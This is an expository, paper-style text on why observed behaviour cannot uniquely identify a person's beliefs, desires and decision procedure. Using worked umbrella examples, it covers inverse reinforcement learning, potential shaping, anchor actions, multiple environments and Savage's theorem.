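# Non-identifiability of beliefs, desires and rationality in models of human behaviour

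## Explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and a decision procedure

People usually explain an action by a belief and a desire. Someone carries an umbrella because they think it will rain and they want to stay dry. Such explanations tend to leave out the decision procedure, which is how the person gets from the belief and the desire to the act. Two people can agree about the weather and dislike getting wet equally, yet one leaves the umbrella at home more often because their decision procedures differ.

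An observer sees what a person does, but not the beliefs, desires or decision procedure behind it. Many combinations of the three produce the same behaviour, even combinations that differ on something as basic as whether the person likes getting wet, so the observer cannot identify a single combination from behaviour alone. This problem is called the non-identifiability of beliefs, desires and rationality. Economists ran into it while estimating people's preferences from records of their choices. Computer scientists ran into it again in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do, often so that a machine can pursue the same goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that economists and computer scientists arrived at much the same mathematics.

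### The formal pieces

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) borrows a version of the everyday picture from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In this version, a belief is a probability distribution over possible states of the world, and a desire is a weighting of possible futures. An agent forms an intention from its beliefs and desires, and the intention leads to an action.

In the literature on inferring preferences, *subjective beliefs* are the probabilities, possibly wrong, that a person assigns to states of the world and to the results of their actions. A *reward function* represents numerically what the person wants. A *decision procedure* turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes the person's biases and slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the decision procedure a "planner"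 and include false beliefs in it, so their model has two hidden parts instead of three.

The usual setting for these models is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

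A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, which is the most that anyone can learn from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer that knows a person's whole policy from the start. They point out that this observer has nothing left to learn from the person's actions, because it can already predict them perfectly.

### The umbrella example

A person decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Let *q* be the chance of rain they believe in, *L* their dislike of getting wet, and *c* the burden of carrying the umbrella. Leaving it at home costs them *qL* on average and taking it costs *c*, so taking it is better by *qL* − *c*. Someone who never slipped would take the umbrella whenever that difference was positive. Real people are less regular, so the model lets the difference shift the odds:

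P(take) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*qL* − *c*)))

The number *b* is the person's *choice consistency*. At *b* = 0 they are equally likely to pick either option. With a large positive *b* they nearly always pick the better option, and with a negative *b* they pick the worse one more often. Economists call the general form of this rule the multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers call it softmax. The belief is *q*, the reward function is made up of *L* and *c*, and the decision procedure is the rule together with its *b*.

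Now suppose that all mornings look alike and the person takes the umbrella on 73.1% of them. The odds of taking it are 0.731 to 0.269, or about 2.72, and their natural logarithm is 1, so *b*(*qL* − *c*) = 1. The behaviour gives only this one equation for four unknowns. Here are four solutions.

| Reading | *b* | *q* | *L* | *c* | *qL* − *c* | *b*(*qL* − *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
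| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | −4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Reading 1 describes someone who thinks rain is 50% likely and dislikes getting soaked four times as much as carrying the umbrella. The person in reading 2 thinks rain is unlikely but dreads it. The person in reading 3 dislikes rain less than the person in reading 1 but acts on that dislike more reliably.

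In reading 4, the person enjoys getting wet and, to a lesser degree, enjoys carrying an umbrella. Going out without it is worth 2 to them on average and taking it is worth 1, so by their own preferences they should leave it at home. They take it on 73% of mornings because their decision procedure favours whatever they like less. This construction comes from Armstrong and Mindermann. Reversing both the reward function and the decision procedure leaves the behaviour unchanged. The record of mornings therefore provides no evidence against reading 4, though most people would call it absurd.

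These readings differ in more than their units. Doubling *L* and *c* while halving *b* changes only the scale of the person's likes and dislikes. The ratio of *L* to *c* does not depend on that scale, and it is 4 in reading 1, 10 in reading 2 and 3 in reading 3. Reading 4 has the same ratio as reading 1, but *L* and *c* both have the opposite sign.

Like these four, any combination of a belief *q*, a dislike *L* and a nonzero *b* fits exactly if *c* = *qL* − 1/*b*. One such combination describes a person who is certain that it will stay dry (*q* = 0) and takes the umbrella because they like having it with them (*b* = 1, *c* = −1).

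### What the data can and cannot settle

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. Suppose the person took the umbrella on 73 of 100 recorded mornings. All four readings give each morning's choice the same probability, so their likelihoods are equal. A fifth hypothesis, reading 1 with a heavier umbrella (*c* = 2), predicts that the person takes the umbrella half the time, which makes the record about 59,000 times less probable than it is under the other four. A hundred mornings are therefore enough to rule out a wrong policy such as this one, but they can't distinguish between hypotheses that share the right policy.

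A desire on its own does not have a likelihood, because the probability of the record given *L* = 4 also depends on *q*, *c* and *b*. Armstrong and Mindermann state the point for policies in general. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over possible decision procedures, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand, and the sum is undefined without those weights. These weights are a *prior*, the probabilities that someone gives to hypotheses before looking at the data. Multiplying the prior of each hypothesis by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the probabilities after taking the data into account.

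Econometrics has a clear vocabulary for this problem. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the assumed model, would determine it uniquely. The textbook example dates from 1915, when the economist Philip Wright pointed out that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Economists could observe only prices and quantities, not the supply and demand curves that produced them.

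Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probability to every observation of a given kind, as the four umbrella readings do for ordinary mornings. They may still differ on another kind of observation, such as a diary or a brain scan. A quantity is *partially identified* if unlimited data narrow it to a set of values without singling one out. The umbrella record narrows the values very little. It excludes *b* = 0, because a coin-tosser would take the umbrella on half of all mornings, but it excludes no value of *q*.

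Dufour and Hsiao (2006), in a Palgrave entry on identification, note that a function of the unknowns can be identifiable even when the unknowns are not, provided all observationally equivalent hypotheses agree on its value. In the umbrella example, that function is *b*(*qL* − *c*), which equals 1 in every reading. It combines belief, desire and consistency into one number, and further observations on the same sort of morning cannot separate them. Better statistical methods would not help either. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that two reward functions that lead to the same policy give the data the same distribution, so no estimator using those data can tell them apart.

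Kang's note also contains a quieter example, which concerns the meaning of *b* itself. Why does the person leave the umbrella at home on 27% of mornings? Economists usually put it down to circumstances that the observer misses, such as a sore shoulder or a full bag. The person always makes the best choice, and what is best varies a little from day to day. A popular model in machine learning instead gives the person a direct reward for keeping their choices varied. Kang proves that with matching settings the two models yield the same policy and the same records, although one of them describes a flawless chooser and the other describes someone with a taste for randomness. (Neither covers reading 4, since both require a positive *b*.)

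### Counting the unknowns

A richer record than the one in the small umbrella model leaves more undetermined, as a count of the free numbers shows. Suppose a Markov decision process has three states, say clear, cloudy and rainy mornings, and the same two actions. Its policy has one free number per state, the probability of taking the umbrella, because the probability of leaving it is one minus that. An observer can therefore learn 3 numbers.

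The unobserved quantities include 6 rewards, one for each action in each state. The person also has beliefs about what follows each of these 6 combinations. Each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so two are free, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 more unknowns. The discount factor adds 1, for a total of 19 unknowns against 3 equations.

For |S| states and |A| actions, the policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers and the explanation has 1 + |S|²|A|. With ten states and four actions, the counts are 30 and 401, and the gap grows as states and actions are added. Rawat and Rust print a slightly different formula, which would give 22 instead of 19 for three states and two actions, because it counts three rewards instead of six and all eighteen transition probabilities instead of the twelve that are free. Their conclusion that the policy does not determine the explanation holds under both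 formulas.

Under the softmax rule, the policy varies continuously with the rewards, beliefs and discount factor. By a standard theorem of topology, no continuous function can encode nineteen numbers in three without loss, so some different explanations must produce the same policy. Having more unknowns than equations would not be enough to prove this, because a discontinuous function could encode the nineteen numbers without loss.

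Further assumptions can remove some of the nineteen unknowns. The count allows for a person who thinks, as some people do, that leaving the umbrella at home brings on the rain. If this person instead believes that tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, the 12 unknowns for beliefs fall to 6, leaving 13 in total. If the person's beliefs also match how the weather really behaves, which economists call rational expectations, the observer can estimate those probabilities from weather records. That still leaves 7 unknowns and only 3 equations. These counts also hold the decision procedure fixed, since they assume that the person pursues discounted reward with a known amount of noise. Letting *b* vary adds one more unknown, and letting the procedure be any map from reward functions to policies adds too many to count usefully.

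### Predicting people and explaining them

A *world model* explains its observations by hypotheses about what produced them, and predicts from those hypotheses. If the observations are things that people wrote or did, their causes include people's beliefs, aims and ways of deciding. These are *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain data but that never appear in the data. Andreas describes a body of text this way. An agent drawn from a population has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate, and produces an utterance, but the training set contains only the utterance. A model that has to continue an essay on the sentience of root vegetables will do better if it represents what else such an author is likely to believe. So a system trained on human data can predict better by representing hidden mental states, even if nobody designed it to. In *Safety from Honesty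 in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) intend Scientist AI to do this by design, explaining human statements by explicit latent causes. Either way, the model faces the umbrella problem with far more unknowns.

A model can sometimes recover authors' beliefs from what they write. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents from three types of imaginary author: some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both. A small language model was trained on the documents without author labels. At the fifth token of a new document, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the author type with 98% accuracy. This worked because the three types write different things. If a fourth type believed none of the first set but recited it to please readers, with the same frequencies as the sincere believers, the two types' documents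 would be statistically identical and no readout could separate them.

What people will do and why they do it are therefore separate questions. The first is easy to answer for the umbrella, because anyone who knows the 73% figure can forecast tomorrow morning's choice as well as possible. A common measure of such forecasts is the average negative log-likelihood per choice, where lower is better. The best achievable score for the umbrella is 0.58, and all four readings achieve it.

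The best-known large-scale attempt at the first question is Centaur, a language model presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Binz and colleagues fine-tuned it on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. On participants left out of training, Centaur scored 0.44 on the same measure, against 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks. These scores mean that Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur predicted choices better than those models in all but one of the experiments compared, and it still did so when a familiar task had a new cover story.

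Researchers dispute whether that amounts to an account of the mind. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replies that it leads away from one, towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that every language model tested on the two-step task, an experiment psychologists use to distinguish habit-like learning from planning, fitted human choices well. The fit of the general-purpose Llama Maverick did not differ significantly from Centaur's (p ≈ 0.095). This is roughly what one would expect if a good fit shows that a system has learned people's policy but leaves open how they arrive at it. The critics have the stronger argument on this point. Testing predictions is still useful because it can rule out accounts of the mind that imply the wrong policy,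 but it cannot rank the accounts that imply the right one.

Much research can stop at the first question. Rawat and Rust note that some economists only summarise behaviour and some machine learning researchers only imitate it, and neither group needs to assume that anyone is rational. The second question matters when someone wants to know whether a change leaves people better off. Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with little past variation to learn from, and economists who wanted to judge a tax cut had to estimate what car buyers value before they could say who would gain. Similarly, in the umbrella example, a lift on a wet morning would help the person in reading 1 but not the person in reading 4, who would rather walk in the rain.

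## Many reward functions behind one rational pattern of behaviour

In the umbrella example, all three hidden parts were unknown. Suppose instead that an observer knows the person's beliefs, which are correct, and the rule by which the person turns values into choices, so that only the reward function is unknown. Behaviour still does not determine the reward function, even if the person is perfectly rational.

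To show why, we can extend the example over many days. Each morning the person is either well or ill with a cold. They will be well tomorrow if they take the umbrella today, and ill if they leave it at home. Carrying it lowers the day's reward by *c*, and being ill lowers it by *k*. The discount factor β is 0.5, so a loss tomorrow counts half as much as the same loss today.

### The all-zero reward

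*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) works out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, assuming the agent always takes the best action. For example, suppose a person carries the umbrella every morning. Carrying it costs them *c* today and prevents a cold tomorrow. A cold costs *k*, and avoiding it tomorrow is worth 0.5*k* today, so the habit is optimal whenever 0.5*k* ≥ *c*. This holds if carrying costs 1 and a cold costs 4, if the costs are 1 and 100, and if both are 0. In the last case the person cares about nothing, so every policy is optimal for them.

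For rewards that depend only on the state, the general condition is that every action *a* satisfies

(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy and under action *a*. The product (I − βP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to someone who follows the observed policy. The condition therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the usual action as under *a*. If R is all zeros, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is always true.

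More data of the same kind do not help. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a zero reward fits the results of any number of experiments, because an indifferent agent may behave exactly like one with preferences. Ng and Russell proposed selecting the reward under which the observed action is better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. In the umbrella case, with a small penalty, that rule picks the strongest dislike of colds that the analyst allows, although the observed behaviour gives no evidence for a strong dislike over a mild one.

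### What choice probabilities reveal

Oddly, a person who sometimes slips is easier to read. A perfect chooser reveals only which action is better, whereas a softmax chooser with known consistency also reveals by how much. Set *b* = 1 for now. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the reward of taking action *a* in state *s* plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·E[V(s')]

V(s), the value of a state, is log Σ exp Q(s,a), a smoothed version of the largest action value available there. The softmax rule gives each action the probability

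π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a')

Now divide the probability of one action by that of another in the same state. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

log(π(a|s) / π(a'|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a')

The choice probabilities determine the differences between action values within each state but not the values themselves, because adding 10 to every action value in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged.

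Suppose the person takes the umbrella on 73.1% of mornings, whether well or ill. The difference in action value is then 1. Illness lowers today's reward by *k* and doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so being well is worth *k* more than being ill, and the earlier inequality becomes the equation 0.5*k* − *c* = 1. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which the person would take the umbrella half the time, but it is one equation with two unknowns. It holds for someone who dislikes colds (*k* = 4) and finds the umbrella a burden (*c* = 1), for someone who doesn't mind colds (*k* = 0) and likes carrying an umbrella (*c* = −1), and for someone who enjoys being ill (*k* = −4) but likes carrying an umbrella enough to outweigh the reduced chance of illness (*c* = −3).

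The last of these people enjoys colds and chooses sensibly by their own preferences, unlike the person in reading 4 of the earlier umbrella table, who follows a perverse decision procedure.

### Potential shaping

The same reasoning gives every reward function that fits. Since the level of the action values in a state is free, subtract any number h(s) from all of them. The value of the state falls by h(s) too, because shifting every term inside the smoothed maximum shifts the result equally. The reward that produces the new action values is whatever remains after subtracting the new discounted future:

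r_h(s,a) = [Q(s,a) − h(s)] − β·E[V(s') − h(s')] = r(s,a) + β·E[h(s')] − h(s)

This change to the reward is called *potential shaping*, and h is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, where they asked which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged.

In the example, h is 0 when the person is well. When they are ill, setting h to −4 turns the first row of this table into the second, and setting h to −8 turns the first row into the third.

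| Person | Well, take | Well, leave | Ill, take | Ill, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes colds | −1 | 0 | −5 | −4 |
| Indifferent to colds | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Enjoys colds | −1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

Each row is one of the three people described above, apart from a constant added to all four rewards in that row. In the first row, being well has value −1.37 and being ill −5.37. Taking the umbrella when well is therefore worth −1 + 0.5(−1.37) ≈ −1.69, and leaving it is worth 0 + 0.5(−5.37) ≈ −2.69. In the second row, both states have value −1.37, so taking the umbrella when well is worth −1 + 0.5(−1.37) ≈ −1.69 and leaving it −2 + 0.5(−1.37) ≈ −2.69. When the person is ill, the two actions are worth −5.69 and −6.69 in the first row, and −1.69 and −2.69 in the second. Taking the umbrella is worth 1 more than leaving it in all four cases, so both people take it on 73.1% of mornings, whether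 well or ill.

Shaping moves reward from one time to another. The second row subtracts 2 from the first row's reward for leaving the umbrella and adds 4, which is worth 2 today, when the person is ill the next day. Over a whole life these changes cancel, except for a term that depends only on the state in which the person began.

For a softmax chooser in one fixed environment, shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward function. If two reward functions produce the same policy, their action values can differ only by a number for each state, and the derivation above then makes one reward a shaped version of the other. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out this degree of underidentification for economists' models. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any value function, exactly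 one reward function yields both that value function and the observed policy. The ambiguity is therefore one free number per state. With two states, for example, there are four rewards and two observed probabilities, which leaves two free numbers. A perfect chooser's behaviour determines the reward even less, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

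### A reward that fits any policy

Setting the potential h equal to V turns the reward into Q(s,a) − V(s), which under the softmax rule is log π(a|s). The logarithm of the observed policy is therefore a reward function that explains the policy perfectly. In the example, it gives −0.31 for taking the umbrella and −1.31 for leaving it, in both states. Because exp(−0.31) and exp(−1.31) are 0.731 and 0.269, which add up to one, every state has value log 1 = 0. A person with this reward has no reason to prefer one future state to another, and chooses only by the immediate reward of each action.

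This works for any policy that gives every action some probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bases an estimation method on it, and notes that the model can rationalise any such policy, even one produced by a different decision process. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that searching over rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly, without rewards. A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that a person is rational. A habit, a superstition or a set of rules learned by heart would fit just as well, provided it depends only on the current state.

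The log-policy reward also appears, less obviously, in a popular family of methods that assume the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues observe that this assumption amounts to a constant value function, so the methods implicitly treat the person as short-sighted. The recovered reward may be a serviceable summary of the behaviour, but it represents someone who carries an umbrella for fear of catching a cold tomorrow as someone who likes umbrellas.

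### Reward scale and choice consistency

So far *b* has been 1. As in the one-morning example, doubling the rewards and halving *b* leaves behaviour unchanged. This still holds when the future matters, because action values grow in proportion to the rewards. We can therefore infer only the product of *b* and the reward from behaviour. Most of the literature fixes *b* by convention and includes its effect in the size of the reward.

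Amin and Singh regard this as superficial, like the choice between counting in dollars or cents. That is fair when the aim is to predict one person, because the trade leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, but less fair when the aim is to compare people. If Ann takes her umbrella more reliably than Bob, she may care more about staying well, or she may be less careless. An observer who sets *b* = 1 for both assumes that she cares more.

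### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, as Kang describes it, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the price of a new engine goes into the model at the start. The calculation builds on work by Hotz and Miller (1993) and by Magnac and Thesmar. Because log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) for every action, the anchor action a* satisfies

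V(s) = r(s,a*) + β·E[V(s')] − log π(a*|s)

V is the only unknown here. There is one linear equation per state, and a discount factor below 1 guarantees a single solution. The remaining rewards then follow from r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β·E[V(s')].

Suppose the person really dislikes colds, as in the first row of the table, and the analyst correctly enters the reward of leaving the umbrella as 0 when well and −4 when ill. Since −log 0.269 = 1.313, the equations are V(well) = 0.5·V(ill) + 1.313 and V(ill) = −4 + 0.5·V(ill) + 1.313. The solution is V(well) = −1.37 and V(ill) = −5.37, which gives the correct rewards for taking the umbrella, −1 when well and −5 when ill.

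A less careful analyst reasons that leaving the umbrella at home is "doing nothing" and gives it a reward of 0 in both states. Both states now have a value of 2.63, and taking the umbrella gets a reward of +1 in each. This analyst concludes that the person likes carrying umbrellas and doesn't mind being ill. The fit is still perfect, so no test on these data would reveal the mistake.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it never stops the model from fitting. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and the example supports this. Adding the same constant to all rewards is harmless, but setting the anchor to zero in every state also assumes that doing nothing is equally pleasant in all of them, which may be false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* offers a wider choice of constraints, such as fixing the average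 reward in each state. In medicine, an analyst could measure that average from records of how patients fared under standard care instead of assuming it. With either constraint, the method assumes that the person plans ahead by softmax with known consistency, and that the analyst knows the person's beliefs and discount factor.

### Watching the same person in a second environment

The alternative is to change what actions lead to. Suppose a vaccine now keeps the person well with or without the umbrella, and the person knows it. Tomorrow's health no longer depends on today's choice, so the difference in action value is just −*c*. Someone who dislikes colds and finds the umbrella a burden will take it on 26.9% of mornings, someone indifferent to colds still on 73.1%, and someone who enjoys them on 95.3%. If the observer sees 26.9%, then *c* = 1, and the old equation 0.5*k* − *c* = 1 gives *k*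 = 4.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. In each environment, log π(a|s) equals r(s,a) + β·E[V(s')] − V(s). Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's cancels the reward and leaves, for each state and action, a linear equation in the two value functions. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine at least one of the value functions up to a constant, and therefore the reward up to a constant. The constant always remains, because adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 1/(1 − β) and changes no choice. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) study two and three experts with a common reward and likewise find one degree of freedom that observing policies cannot remove.

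*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to define when two environments differ enough to identify a reward. The observer fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can change the reward in exactly the same way. In a simpler case, a person's umbrella affects neither their health nor the weather. Watching them in rainy Bergen and then in dry Cairo cannot reveal whether they like rainy days as such, because nothing they do with an umbrella brings a rainy day closer in either city. Two very different climates can therefore fail to identify a reward even when a single vaccine would be enough.

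Identifying the reward is also hard in practice when the environments differ only slightly. If the vaccine prevented 5% of the colds, the three people in the table would take the umbrella on 71.1%, 73.1% and 75.0% of mornings. These differences are enough to identify the reward in principle, but the observer would need about 2,000 mornings before a gap of two percentage points reached twice its standard error, and small errors in the observed percentages would produce large errors in *k*.

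Cao and colleagues show that a different discount factor can serve as the second environment, so an observer could compare two people who have the same tastes but differ in patience. They also show that a deadline can help. On the last day of a fixed period, the person has no later days to consider, so their choice reveals only the immediate reward. This requires that the person's tastes stay constant as the deadline approaches, and that the observer knows what the end itself is worth to them and can watch many such periods.

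All these results assume that reward depends only on the state and the action. If it may also depend on the next state, potential shaping can base its additions and subtractions on the transitions that actually happen, and they then cancel under any dynamics with the same discount factor. For example, disliking each ill day by 4 would lead to the same choices as disliking the day before each ill day by 2, whether the illness is starting or continuing, and this would hold with or without the vaccine.

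### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. Their agents always act optimally, and their rewards depend only on the state. In one of their mazes, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that a square y is too, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever this adds no steps. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. In one arrangement, the agent prefers y once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows how the two rewards compare.

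An observer with complete control over the dynamics needs few experiments. The observer pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner state. Each round halves the candidates for best state, and a similar search finds the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which places that state on a scale from 0 to 1, much as economists measure utility with gambles. All states can go through this step at once, so about 21 experiments are enough for 100 states and a precision of one per cent. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extended the approach to learning from a series of tasks, with the aim of generalising to new ones.

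Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has such control over a real person's circumstances, so they also tested an observer who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

The most recent work keeps the limited set of environments and adds noisy choices. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then request each new demonstration in the environment where behaviour should be most sensitive to what is still uncertain about the reward. They prove that, after this first pass, the loss from acting on the estimated reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion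 to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of available environments. In new environments, further error can remain from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

In their test with 100 random mazes, a version without the opening tour did as well after 20 demonstrations as simple rotation did after 100. The proof does not cover that version, and the version it does cover caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal and the expert wandered at random, which showed that the squares it could reach were all equally rewarding.

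The expert in these tests was a simulation that followed the softmax rule exactly, with a known *b*. The results therefore show how quickly an observer can learn if the assumptions hold, but not whether people satisfy them. Villin and colleagues do allow for a wrong *b* or other departures from optimal choice, but this adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short. People's choices in a second environment also depend on their beliefs about it. Someone who dislikes colds but doesn't believe the vaccine works will keep taking the umbrella on 73.1% of mornings. An observer who assumes that they trust the vaccine will conclude that they like carrying umbrellas and don't mind being ill.

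## How beliefs and desires can be traded against each other

Someone who dislikes colds but distrusts the vaccine is choosing sensibly when they refuse it. An observer who concludes that this person doesn't mind colds would be wrong only because they assumed the person trusts the vaccine. Such mistakes can be very large. When a person's beliefs are unknown, nearly any belief will fit their choices if the observer adjusts the desires they attribute to the person, even when the person's decision procedure is known and flawless.

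Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* uses health insurance to illustrate the problem. Someone who buys a policy may think an injury is likely, or may think it is unlikely but dread it, and the purchase is consistent with either. A government that wants people to wear seat belts has the same difficulty working out why some drivers don't, and the reason affects what it should do. It should get the belts redesigned if drivers find them uncomfortable, but run an information campaign if drivers believe that only reckless people crash.

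### Trading beliefs for utilities in a single choice

Let p(s) be the probability that a person gives to state *s*, and let u(s,x) be the utility of outcome *x* in that state. The person ranks options by the sum of p(s)u(s,x) over all states. Now pick any other probabilities q(s), as long as q is above zero wherever p is. Multiplying and dividing by q(s) gives

p(s)u(s,x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)]u(s,x)

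The left side is one term of the sum for a person with belief p and utility u. The right side is the same term for a person with belief q, whose utility in each state is u multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Since the terms are equal, the sums are equal for every option. The two people therefore make the same choices, and if they are softmax choosers with the same *b*, their choice frequencies are also the same.

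Readings 1 and 2 of the umbrella example are related in nearly this way. If we lower the chance of rain in reading 1 from 0.5 to 0.2, the identity multiplies utilities by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 when it rains and by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 when it stays dry.

| Person | Believed chance of rain | Rain, take | Rain, leave | Dry, take | Dry, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Reading 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
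| Reading 1, rescaled | 0.2 | −2.5 | −10 | −0.625 | 0 |

In all three rows, taking the umbrella is worth −1 on average and leaving it is worth −2. But a new kind of offer could distinguish the first two. Suppose a neighbour offers to carry the umbrella, and the person can choose help on rainy days or on dry days. The person in reading 1 has no preference. The person in reading 2 prefers help on dry days, because they think dry days are four times as common as rainy ones. The person in the third row also expects four times as many dry days, but a burden bothers them four times as much in the rain, so they have no preference either. No offer made before the weather is known could distinguish them from the person in reading 1.

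### Trading beliefs for rewards over time

When today's action affects tomorrow, the observer also has to guess what the person thinks their actions lead to. Rewards can absorb any error in that guess. Start from a softmax chooser with reward r and believed transition probabilities p, who therefore has action values Q and state values V. For any other beliefs p', define

r'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β·E_p'[V(s')]

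A person with reward r' and beliefs p' has the same action values as the original person. With the old V, r'(s,a) + β·E_p'[V(s')] equals Q(s,a), and V is still the smoothed maximum of Q. The old Q and V therefore solve the new person's equations, which have only one solution when the discount factor β is below 1. The policy depends only on Q, so it stays the same.

Substituting for Q shows where the adjustment goes:

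r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·(E_p[V(s')] − E_p'[V(s')])

If the expected future value after an action is higher under the old beliefs than under the new ones, the new reward function adds the difference to the reward for that action.

The person in the cold example dislikes colds (*k* = 4, *c* = 1) and correctly believes that the umbrella prevents them. Two other people behave identically. One thinks they are equally likely to be healthy or ill tomorrow whatever they do, and the other thinks that umbrellas cause colds and going without one prevents them.

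| Believed effect of the umbrella | Well, take | Well, leave | Ill, take | Ill, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents colds | −1 | 0 | −5 | −4 |
| No effect | 0 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Causes colds | 1 | −2 | −3 | −6 |

Being ill has a reward of −4 for all three people. The first dislikes carrying the umbrella but takes it to protect their health. The second enjoys carrying it, for a reward of 1. The third gets a reward of 3 from carrying it but expects it to cause a cold tomorrow, with a discounted reward of −2, so the net advantage is again 1. All three take the umbrella on 73.1% of mornings, whether they are well or ill. Potential shaping adds another free number per state to each row.

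The one-step identity holds only if q gives positive probability to everything that p does. The sequential version doesn't need this condition, because its reward depends on the action and can compensate for any belief about what follows. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot always do this. With such a reward, someone who believed that umbrellas had no effect would have no reason to favour either action, and would take the umbrella half the time.

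### Why bets seem to reveal beliefs

One could try to infer a person's beliefs by offering them bets. If they are indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it doesn't, they presumably think the two equally likely. The statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem in 1954. He assumed that a person can rank all *acts*, where an act specifies an outcome for each state of the world, and he set conditions on the ranking. For example, the person's preferences among outcomes must not depend on the state, and which event they would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Anyone who meets all the conditions ranks acts by expected utility, and the theorem appears to give them exactly one set of probabilities.

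Savage's probabilities are unique only among accounts in which utility is the same in every state, and a person can meet all his conditions without having such a utility function. The observer can therefore still use the identity to change the probabilities by letting utility vary between states. In the bet on rain, the person in reading 1 is indifferent between the two £10 bets, but so is the rescaled person in the third row of the first table, who thinks rain only 20% likely and values £10 four times as much on a rainy day. Inferring a belief of 50% from the bet assumes that money is worth the same in both kinds of weather.

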